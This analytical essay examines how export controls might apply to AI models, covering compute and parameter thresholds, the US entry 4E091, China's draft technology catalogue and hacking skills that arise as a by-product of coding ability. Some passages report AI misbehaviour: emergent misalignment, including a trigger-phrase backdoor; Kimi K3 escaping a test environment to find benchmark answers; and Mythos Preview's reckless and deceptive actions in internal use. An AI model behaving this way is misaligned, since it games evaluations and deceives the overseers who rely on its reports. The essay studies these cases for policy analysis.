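Predictions of task performance are less reliable across many studies. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that simple curves often fit when researchers hold everything else constant, but often fail when models come from different developers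 with different training methods. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still called reliable prediction of task performance "a challenge".

A developer may forecast more accurately than these figures suggest, since it can train its own series of small models under identical conditions. Forecasting is harder for a government that wants to compare models from ten companies. All of these methods forecast scores on existing tests, so they can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

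The evidence is mixed on how predictable Mythos Preview's capabilities were. The model scored well above the previously clear trend over time in Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought this should have surprised nobody, because the model was larger than its predecessors and a trend over time doesn't account for size. Among outside evaluators, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Some improvement was therefore fairly easy to foresee, but its size, which an official needs to know to set a numerical limit, was much harder to predict.

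### Training for the ability, or for something close to it

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to run an attacker's program on someone else's computer. In an Anthropic test, the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets, which the older models had never done.

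*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities. It calls them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and adds that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

The description of how the model works makes it plausible that its ability to find security flaws was unplanned. The model reads the source code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging code if necessary, and tries again. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug does nearly the same things in the same order, so a developer that trains a model to fix bugs also trains most of the skills needed to find security flaws.

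Still, this is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. General training data may well include a good deal of material about computer security, even if nobody put it there to teach the model to hack, and the word "explicitly" does not rule that out.

Moonshot has measured how much such material matters. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and published results from an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro with nothing removed from its training solved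 90.5%.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. The first was security-related text in the general data for an intermediate stage of training. The second was security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks, a check scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The released model solved 81%.

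Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. But somebody chose to include security tasks in reinforcement learning, even if the aim was a model that could help defenders.

The comparison nevertheless supports Anthropic's explanation fairly well. K3.1 Pro trained with the security material scored 57.2 points more than K3, and removing that material lowered its score by only 9.5 points. About five-sixths of the improvement remained, presumably because it came from general coding and problem-solving. Some of it may instead have come from security material that the filters missed, or from knowledge of security that carried over from K3. The 9.5-point drop is also more significant than it seems, because scores were close to the test's maximum and the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

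AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. On Moonshot's own test, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score before Moonshot reduced its hacking ability, but the released version came in just below it. A developer that can adjust an ability by ten points could also aim for just under a legal limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on security material again.

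When a model learns to hack because it was trained to program, the ability is better described as a by-product than an accident. Some models, however, are openly built for security work. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive analysis and made it less likely to refuse such requests. The case is less clear for Mythos Preview and K3.1 Pro, whose developers may not have wanted better hackers but deliberately spent heavily on skills that hacking requires. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once, with an emphasis on long coding projects that the model carries out by itself. After 2026, no leading developer can reasonably call the resulting hacking ability unforeseeable.

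Outside computer security, there is less evidence for the same argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) reason from commercial incentives. They argue that no company would build a specialised AI system for nuclear weapons design, because there is no market for one. But developers earn more from a general-purpose model that is good at mathematics, coding and science, and such a model "inherits latent competence in explosives geometry". This is a sensible prediction, but they do not measure how much competence a model inherits or show whether it would be enough to matter.

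There is also some evidence that a model can gain general skill without gaining dangerous skill to the same degree. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed leading American models by a wide margin on cyber exploits. It linked this to an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of an Anthropic model. If the allegation is true, a developer that copies a rival model's everyday work may get its everyday skill without all of its hacking ability. Two models with similar coding scores could then differ considerably in how dangerous they are.

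### When developers find out

In the two best-documented cases of 2026, the developers noticed dangerous abilities before release and could have applied for a licence. Anthropic discovered during its own testing what Mythos Preview could do, and for that reason first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers. Moonshot saw exploit skills rise steadily as it trained K3.1 Pro and measured the effect of its cuts before it published the weights.

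These were experienced developers testing for an ability that they already worried about. Other abilities have been discovered long after a model's release. In 2022, two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, researchers were still finding new ways to improve its performance. Several groups found that large models solved many more problems, with no change to their weights, if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps first. Wei and colleagues concluded that we probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can perform from a few examples in a prompt. Even a careful test before release can therefore understate what a model will be able to do a year later.

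A late discovery does much more harm with open weights, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Discovery during internal use could also come too late under American rules. If a model's weights were controlled technology, sharing them with a foreign engineer on the development team would be a deemed export, and that may happen months before anyone tests the finished model.

### What a model tends to do

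A model's danger depends on its dispositions as well as its abilities. Its dispositions are what it tends to do when nobody has specified its behaviour, and training can change them in ways the developer did not intend.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

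"Emergent" here means that the effects of narrow training spread to other subjects, not that a larger model crossed a threshold. The flawed code alone did not cause this. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but still behaved well on other questions. They also trained a model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. That model gave harmful answers only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

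The effect was weaker in some other models, and the 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected. But nobody designed this disposition, and the buyer of an open-weight model could produce it by accident by training the model on a small set of examples.

Dispositions can also make a model less dangerous. Most developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Regulators could hardly rely on these refusals when writing a list entry, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training, much as the buyer of a frequency changer can remove a software limit on its speed.

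Harmful dispositions cause a different problem for export control, because officials who vet a buyer assume that the controlled item does nothing by itself. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in the monitored internal use that followed. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic describes the final model as "greatly improved", though not entirely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour. The users were Anthropic's own employees, who would have passed any end-user check.

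## Are AI models on any control list?

Neither the four multilateral regimes nor the United States has a list entry in force for general-purpose AI models. The United States wrote one in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026, it restricted two models by naming them in a letter instead. China published draft entries in October 2026 and so far only requires exporters to register. A model can still fall under an older entry for something else, such as a missile, if its developer built it for that purpose.

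### Models under existing entries

Most entries for software and technology depend on an entry for a physical item and cover what people need to develop, produce or use it. According to SIPRI, a trained model could count as either software or technology. The weights run as part of a program, which makes them software. The Wassenaar definition of technical data also includes diagrams, models and formulae. That wording is broad enough to cover a file of weights, though its drafters probably had other kinds of model in mind.

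Suppose a company trains a small image-recognition model on footage from the camera of a listed cruise missile, so that the missile can find its target in the last seconds of flight. The model has no other use, so it is "specially designed" software even in the MTCR's narrow sense. If a list entry sets a level of accuracy that the missile reaches only with this model, the weights could also be "required" technology. The company needs a licence to export the weights, although no entry mentions AI.

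Now suppose an engineer at the same company uses a general-purpose model to write the missile's guidance code. The model may have contributed more to the weapon than the image recogniser did, but it fails the "specially designed" test because its developer did not design it for missiles in particular.

The model also usually fails the "required" test, because the engineer could have reached the same accuracy with a different model or a colleague's help. The weights might contain something close to a controlled recipe, such as the ageing treatment for a very strong steel. But that knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that also encode French grammar and cookery, and nobody can isolate it and classify it separately.

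Kolja Brockmann, who wrote the SIPRI analysis, suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms reveal almost nothing about a model's purpose, since every developer uses them. Training data reveals more because someone chose and labelled it, and a set of labelled radar images of tanks has few civilian uses. Arms manufacturers often label their own data or commission a custom set, which makes their models fairly easy to classify.

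This approach works only when the developer intended the ability. It misses dangerous abilities that are by-products of general training, as hacking skill largely was in Anthropic's and Moonshot's models. An official who examined the training plan of a model like Mythos Preview would find a lot of ordinary programming and little that pointed to an attack tool.

The full phrase in most software entries is "specially designed or modified", and "modified" matters for open-weight models. A company that downloads a general-purpose model and trains it further on missile footage has modified it for a listed item. The company must then apply for a licence for the new weights, even though the original weights did not need one.

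The public-domain exemption frees any model from control if people can freely download and pass on its weights. This makes little difference to today's general-purpose models, which mostly fall outside the entries. It would matter much more if governments wrote new entries for them, because a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights. Some developers publish weights under a licence that limits who may redistribute them, and those models might not qualify.

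Catch-all controls can cover a general-purpose model whatever its design. SIPRI notes that they apply if the model is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. They apply only if the seller knows or suspects this. Some companies and researchers do not realise that sending a model abroad makes them exporters.

Brockmann doubts that lists could cover all widely useful models without serious harm to trade and AI development. He proposes new entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would make the related models easier to classify. That seems workable for narrow systems, but it doesn't solve the problem for general-purpose models. To choose a parameter for those, drafters would need to know which military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to deserve special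 restrictions, and states have not agreed on this.

### When the model's answer is the export

Some of a model's answers might fall under a control-list entry even if its weights do not. Controlled technology includes technical assistance and technical data, such as formulae and instructions, and a chatbot provides both on request. Suppose a user abroad asks an American model how to heat-treat a maraging steel so that its tensile strength exceeds 1,950 MPa, and the model gives a correct and complete recipe that nobody has published. An American metallurgist who emailed the same recipe would probably need a licence. By the same reasoning, the model's developer has exported controlled technology, even though no employee saw the message.

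Control lists exempt public information, and models learn largely from public text. This is a good argument for exempting a model's output when the model repeats something from a journal. The argument is weaker when the model has combined scattered facts or worked out a missing step by itself, because nobody has made the result public.

Another objection is that export law assumes an exporter can classify an item before sending it, which a developer whose model answers millions of questions a day cannot do for each answer. Whether the recipe is controlled depends on whether the steel reaches 1,950 MPa, and finding out might require making the steel.

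This argument applies most naturally to models that customers use over the internet. If a buyer abroad has the weights and runs the model on its own computers, the answers do not cross a border. A control on outputs would therefore cover online access, which control-list entries for weights do not, but would miss downloaded copies.

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may itself require an export licence. Few people know enough about centrifuges or nerve agents to judge whether a model's advice would work, and many of them are citizens of other countries. An American developer might invite a British centrifuge engineer to its office in California to question an unreleased model. If the model gives good advice, the developer may have released controlled technology to a foreign person, which is a deemed export. Poor advice would not need a licence, so the developer cannot tell whether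 it needs one until it has run the test.

An engineer in Britain who explains by video which step of the model's answer is wrong may also be exporting technology.

Developers can avoid some of this by applying in advance for a licence that covers a whole subject, but that takes time, and they may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They can also limit testing to citizens and permanent residents, which leaves fewer experts to choose from. Or they can replace the dangerous questions with harmless ones that need similar skills, such as how to make a permitted chemical. This is probably the easiest solution, but it measures the danger less directly.

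### The American entry of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first American attempt to list general-purpose models. It created entry 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the weights of closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-eleventh of that threshold.

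Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, including close allies. BIS thought that thieves or smugglers might obtain them even from a trustworthy company in a friendly country with good export controls. Training compute determined which models needed a licence. Officials were to consider a model's performance only when reviewing an application, along with how sensitive the destination was and what security the recipient promised.

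BIS chose to control weights because the rest of a model is hard to keep secret. Developers often publish the basic architecture and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse-engineer what they do not publish. Training new weights may be much harder.

BIS argued for using compute because progress in AI had come partly from dramatic increases in the computing power and data behind the largest models. Leading developers were still increasing both severalfold each year. BIS concluded that it could restrict the spread of advanced AI by controlling the large groups of chips needed for training and the weights that training produced.

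BIS described specific dangers, including help for non-experts who want to make chemical or biological weapons, support for cyberattacks, and mass surveillance. The entry had no measure of any of these, so it used compute as a proxy.

To avoid controlling what foreign buyers could already get, the entry exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published open-weight model. The effective threshold could therefore rise without a new regulation. If officials compared models by training compute, and a developer published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence.

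Officials had applied the same logic to computers in the 1990s, when they raised the limit to match what was widely on sale, but they had relied on sales forecasts that were sometimes wrong. The exemption for AI models relied instead on published models, which anyone can check. Its weakness was that it let foreign developers influence the American threshold. A Chinese company could have freed America's closed models from control by publishing a sufficiently powerful model of its own, however dangerous that model was.

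The other feature dealt with models derived from open weights. Training compute adds up over a model's life, so a hospital that took a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and privately trained it a little further on medical records would own closed weights above the threshold. The rule treated derived models separately so that a modest amount of extra training did not bring them under control. This treatment is harder to justify for dangerous abilities, because a small amount of further training can greatly change what a model does, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

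Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. There is therefore no record of how the entry worked in practice, such as how many models it covered or whether developers trained models just below the threshold. The new rule restricts chips and the computing power that foreign data centres rent out, but does not replace the entry for weights.

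### China's draft catalogue

China controls technology exports partly through a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries maintain. Exporters may not send technologies on its prohibited list abroad, and they need a licence for those on its restricted list. The catalogue protects commercial advantages as well as security. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation, notes that in July 2025 China added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, and interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these methods.

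On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed 40 additions in Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, so the numbers below come from the draft and may change in the final catalogue.

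The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities are among the world's best, which means a place in the global top ten.

The compute figure is the same as in the abandoned American entry. The ranking comes from mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, so a model could need a licence in March and no longer need one in September if better models have overtaken it.

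Other conditions concern the source of the training data. The draft prohibits exporting models that provide services after being trained on what Chinese law calls "core" data, and restricts exporting those trained on "important" data, a less sensitive class. These conditions could affect even a fairly weak model, because the worry is that it might reveal something about the data.

Rong compares several Chinese models with the conditions. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, below the threshold, but it ranks in the top ten. Only ERNIE 5.0 seems likely to need a licence, because the draft excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek, for example, has published V4-Pro's complete weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse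 them.

The ministries treat a new open-weight release differently from one that has already happened. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, so a developer could file the form and publish almost at once. The release is still formally an export that the government knows about in advance. Officials could therefore choose to intervene at the filing stage in the future, an option they would not have if publication were exempt.

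### Access over the internet and the duty to register

The Chinese draft controls the movement of technology out of China and mostly does not restrict foreign use of Chinese models. The developer needs no licence when a foreign customer uses a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Xie and Huang add that online business software and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the control. The developer does need a licence to install a restricted model abroad, for example on the servers of a bank in Dubai. Automatic licensing can apply if the developer puts the model in its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk easier to manage.

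This line makes sense for a government worried about losing technology, because a customer who sends questions over the internet never gets the weights. It does less to stop misuse, because a criminal can still ask an online model for help with a cyberattack, and the developer has to stop them through monitoring and refusals. The American entry had the same limitation, since it applied to weights.

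The ministry's statements give both motives, preventing misuse and protecting a technological lead. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson warns that non-state actors or malicious organisations could use some of the listed technology against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This promise makes sense mainly as a way to protect a lead, because a model is just as useful to an attacker after better models overtake it.

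Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal. Rong argues that the case helped bring about the new controls.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any technology in the draft, including under deals already under way. They must register when they sell the technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, as Manus would have done. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country,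 for what use and at what price.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. That was six days after the announcement, so registration does not seem to have delayed them much. Registration gives Chinese officials a record of which models are going where before anyone has to decide what to refuse, and American regulators never got such a record from 4E091.

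### Numbers for agents, descriptions for hacking tools

An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task by itself over many steps, often using other software as tools. China's draft sets more numerical conditions for agents than for models. Rong reports that the draft restricts agent technology that meets every figure in any one row of this table.

| Ability | Scale | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
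| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in splitting, 90% success on subtasks |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working together at once | At most twice a single agent's completion time, at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, 90% success when combining three or more |

The percentages that Rong reports are much harder to apply than the figures in a steel entry, because they come without a set of tasks. The nuclear list states the temperature at which a laboratory should measure a steel's strength. An agent's success rate depends just as heavily on the difficulty of its tasks. A developer could honestly report 95% on booking flights and 40% on repairing a database for the same agent.

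An agent that succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time but cannot correct its mistakes would complete a 20-step chain only about 12% of the time.

The scale conditions are easy to avoid. A seller could supply an agent with 199 tools and let the buyer connect another, or set a limit of 59 simultaneous agents that the buyer removes. Either change might take the buyer no more than an afternoon. Governments faced the same problem with clusters of cheap computers and with frequency changers whose speed was limited only by software.

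A separate set of conditions seems to describe systems that direct machines in real time. A system has to meet all of them:

- it plans at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once;
- it makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while it controls at least 10 units;
- it beats 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark.

Rong interprets this as a control on military technology, and it would fit a swarm of drones. It may also apply to the decision-making software behind Chinese programs that play strategy games such as *StarCraft II*, some of which beat more than 99% of top human players. The games themselves would stay freely exportable. The draft prohibits altogether the export of high-performance agents built specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. This resembles the older "specially designed" approach but adds a performance threshold.

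The draft defines its computer security entries by function. It prohibits exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it, which helps the code evade detection. It only restricts exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders need it to find and repair flaws. CCTV News quotes the spokesperson as saying that most of the proposed entries have specific technical indicators, but the important boundary here is between two activities, and a model like Mythos Preview does both.

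If the prohibition covered every model able to write malicious code, China could hardly export a leading closed model. That would contradict the ministry's assurance that most AI technology remains freely exportable, so officials probably mean the prohibition to cover only tools built for that purpose. A general-purpose model with the same ability would then be covered only if someone modified it for attack. Governments took the same position decades ago with the wording "specially designed", and it does not solve the problem of capabilities that arise as a by-product.

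### Three models under both texts

This example uses three invented closed-weight models, which are treated as American under entry 4E091 and as Chinese under the draft catalogue. No open-weight model in the example is powerful enough to trigger the American exemption.

Model A is a general-purpose model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters on every token. Its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It ranks fourth in the world.

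Model B, which ranks thirtieth, has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 6% of the threshold in both texts.

Model C has 30 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developer then trained it specifically to find software flaws and write exploits for them. It performs too poorly on everything else to appear in any general ranking.

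| Model | Entry 4E091 | China's three conditions for models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Covered | Restricted, by compute and by rank |
| B | Not covered | Restricted, by parameter count alone |
| C | Not covered | Not restricted |

Model C is the only one built for attack, and no threshold for general-purpose models covers it, but entries that describe a function may still apply. In the United States, C might count as a system specially designed to create intrusion software, under the entry that Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. In China, its developer would probably need at least a licence under the entry on vulnerability discovery, and might face the prohibition on malicious code. Model A could well be better at hacking than C, but the intrusion-software entry would not cover it, because hacking is one of thousands of things it can do.

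If the developers published the weights, the American entry would cover none of the three models. Under the Chinese draft, models A and B would qualify for automatic licensing on release and then fall outside the catalogue. Model C is less clear, because the ministry has not promised easier terms for technology it prohibits.

Model B shows the problem with counting parameters. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) calls the count a key metric of a model's learning capacity, and a model with more parameters can store more knowledge. But B activates only 2.5% of its parameters at a time, so training it took no more compute than training an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters on the same data. Its developer could have avoided needing a licence by choosing 1.9 trillion parameters instead, probably with very little loss of performance.

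In other respects, the parameter count is convenient for a control list. The developer sets it before training starts, an official can check it from the weights file, and a buyer gains little by raising it later. It therefore does well on two of the four tests, because it is known before transfer and stable afterwards, but it does poorly on another because it is easy to game.

Its connection to danger is weak, and for some buyers may even be reversed. At one byte per parameter, B's weights fill about 2 terabytes of memory, which takes more than a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips. A small criminal group would struggle to run B itself but could run model C on a single chip.

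## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

The abandoned American entry 4E091 and China's draft catalogue both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and lawmakers have written similar numbers into rules unrelated to exports. Training compute appeals to them because developers know it early and can express it as a single number. Training compute tracks general ability fairly well among models of the same generation, but much less well when the models are a few years apart or one of them is a specialised tool.

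### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They start from the finding that loss falls smoothly as training compute increases. They argue that a model with a lower loss usually does better at practical tasks, and that a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it.

Heim and Koessler list several practical advantages of using training compute. A developer has to book chips and set a budget before a large training run, so it can estimate the compute before training starts. They also consider the figure cheap to calculate. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission's guidance for each of the two ways to calculate it.

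The first method uses the model's size and the amount of training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²² operations. The second uses the chips' speed and running time. The guidance gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations for a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, which would make the total about 1.3 × 10²⁴, so the guidance's figure is evidently based on chips running at about half their peak speed. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how long they ran, so it could check a developer's figure without seeing the model or its data.

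A developer that stays under a compute threshold by using the same methods with less compute also gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, at a price they call rather optimistic.

There is some direct evidence that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models whose developers keep it secret, partly by working backwards from their benchmark scores. To test this method, Epoch took models whose compute was known, hid the figure for one model at a time, and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is accurate enough to distinguish 10²⁴ from 10²⁶ operations in most cases, but not to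 show which side of a nearby threshold a model is on.

The check also shows where training compute tracks capability less closely. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute for the same scores. It left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computation after training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but its scores matched those expected from 4.6 × 10²⁴.

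### Thresholds in law outside export control

| Law | Threshold in operations | Effect of crossing it | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developer reports its training plans, its security for the weights and its safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
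| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk": developer notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | 10²⁶ | Duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted |

Illinois has enacted legislation with the same three elements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

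None of these laws requires developers to ask permission before training or selling a model. The European law is the strictest. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

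Officials can make exceptions to the European threshold in both directions. A developer may show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold based on other features, such as its training data or number of users. In practice, compute still matters most. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that the Commission put off work on the criteria for these designations.

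### Better algorithms

Researchers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by cleaning the data, improving the architecture and choosing better training settings. Models just below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable every year.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes this a central objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She followed the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer on a public leaderboard, and their average score rose from 39% to 77% in two years. She also points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

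That comparison overstates the problem for a compute threshold, because Hooker compares the models by size and Meta trained its small model on far more text. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, the better model, but took only about five times as much compute to train (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 7 × 10²³). A fivefold gap is still large for models released less than a year apart.

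Suppose that the compute needed for some fixed ability, such as writing a certain kind of exploit, falls threefold every year. After t years the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. Starting from their price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, the two trends together give the following figures.

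| Years later | Compute needed | Approximate chip cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $4 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $230,000 |

An ability that once required training compute right at the American and Chinese thresholds would require less than the European threshold after a little over two years. After four years, a small company could afford to train a model with that ability. The threefold annual decline is an assumption, but a slower decline would only delay the result. If the requirement halved each year, it would still fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations after four years.

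Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress in methods and that nobody is evading the rule. That answer is reasonable for a regulator monitoring the most advanced models. It helps an export authority less, because an exploit does the same damage however little compute was used to train the model that wrote it, unless defenders have fixed the flaw in the meantime.

### Extra computation after training

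A model can often do better if its user uses more computation for each answer. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce hundreds of answers and submit the best one. This extra computation does not count towards training compute.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. With enough repeated attempts or longer reasoning, 10²⁴ might be enough. This is in line with *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on each answer typically reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, it estimates a reduction by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, with 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer.

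Whether this trade makes sense depends on how many answers somebody wants. Training a model with 17 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. The model then uses about two operations per active parameter to produce each token, so an answer of 30,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Matching the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per answer.

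At that rate, the extra computation uses up the saving in training after 100 million to a billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that point, so it would do better to train the larger model. An attacker who wants five thousand good answers would use at most 5 × 10²¹ operations on them, which is less than 1% of the computation used to train the small model. The method therefore suits the buyers that export controls are aimed at better than it suits ordinary businesses.

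*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that performance plateaus, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more computation might not be able to make good use of most of it. Getting past a plateau takes research, which a small criminal group may not be able to do.

Adding this computation to the threshold would not work well either, because the total would depend partly on how people use the model. An exporter cannot know how many chips a buyer will later devote to one problem.

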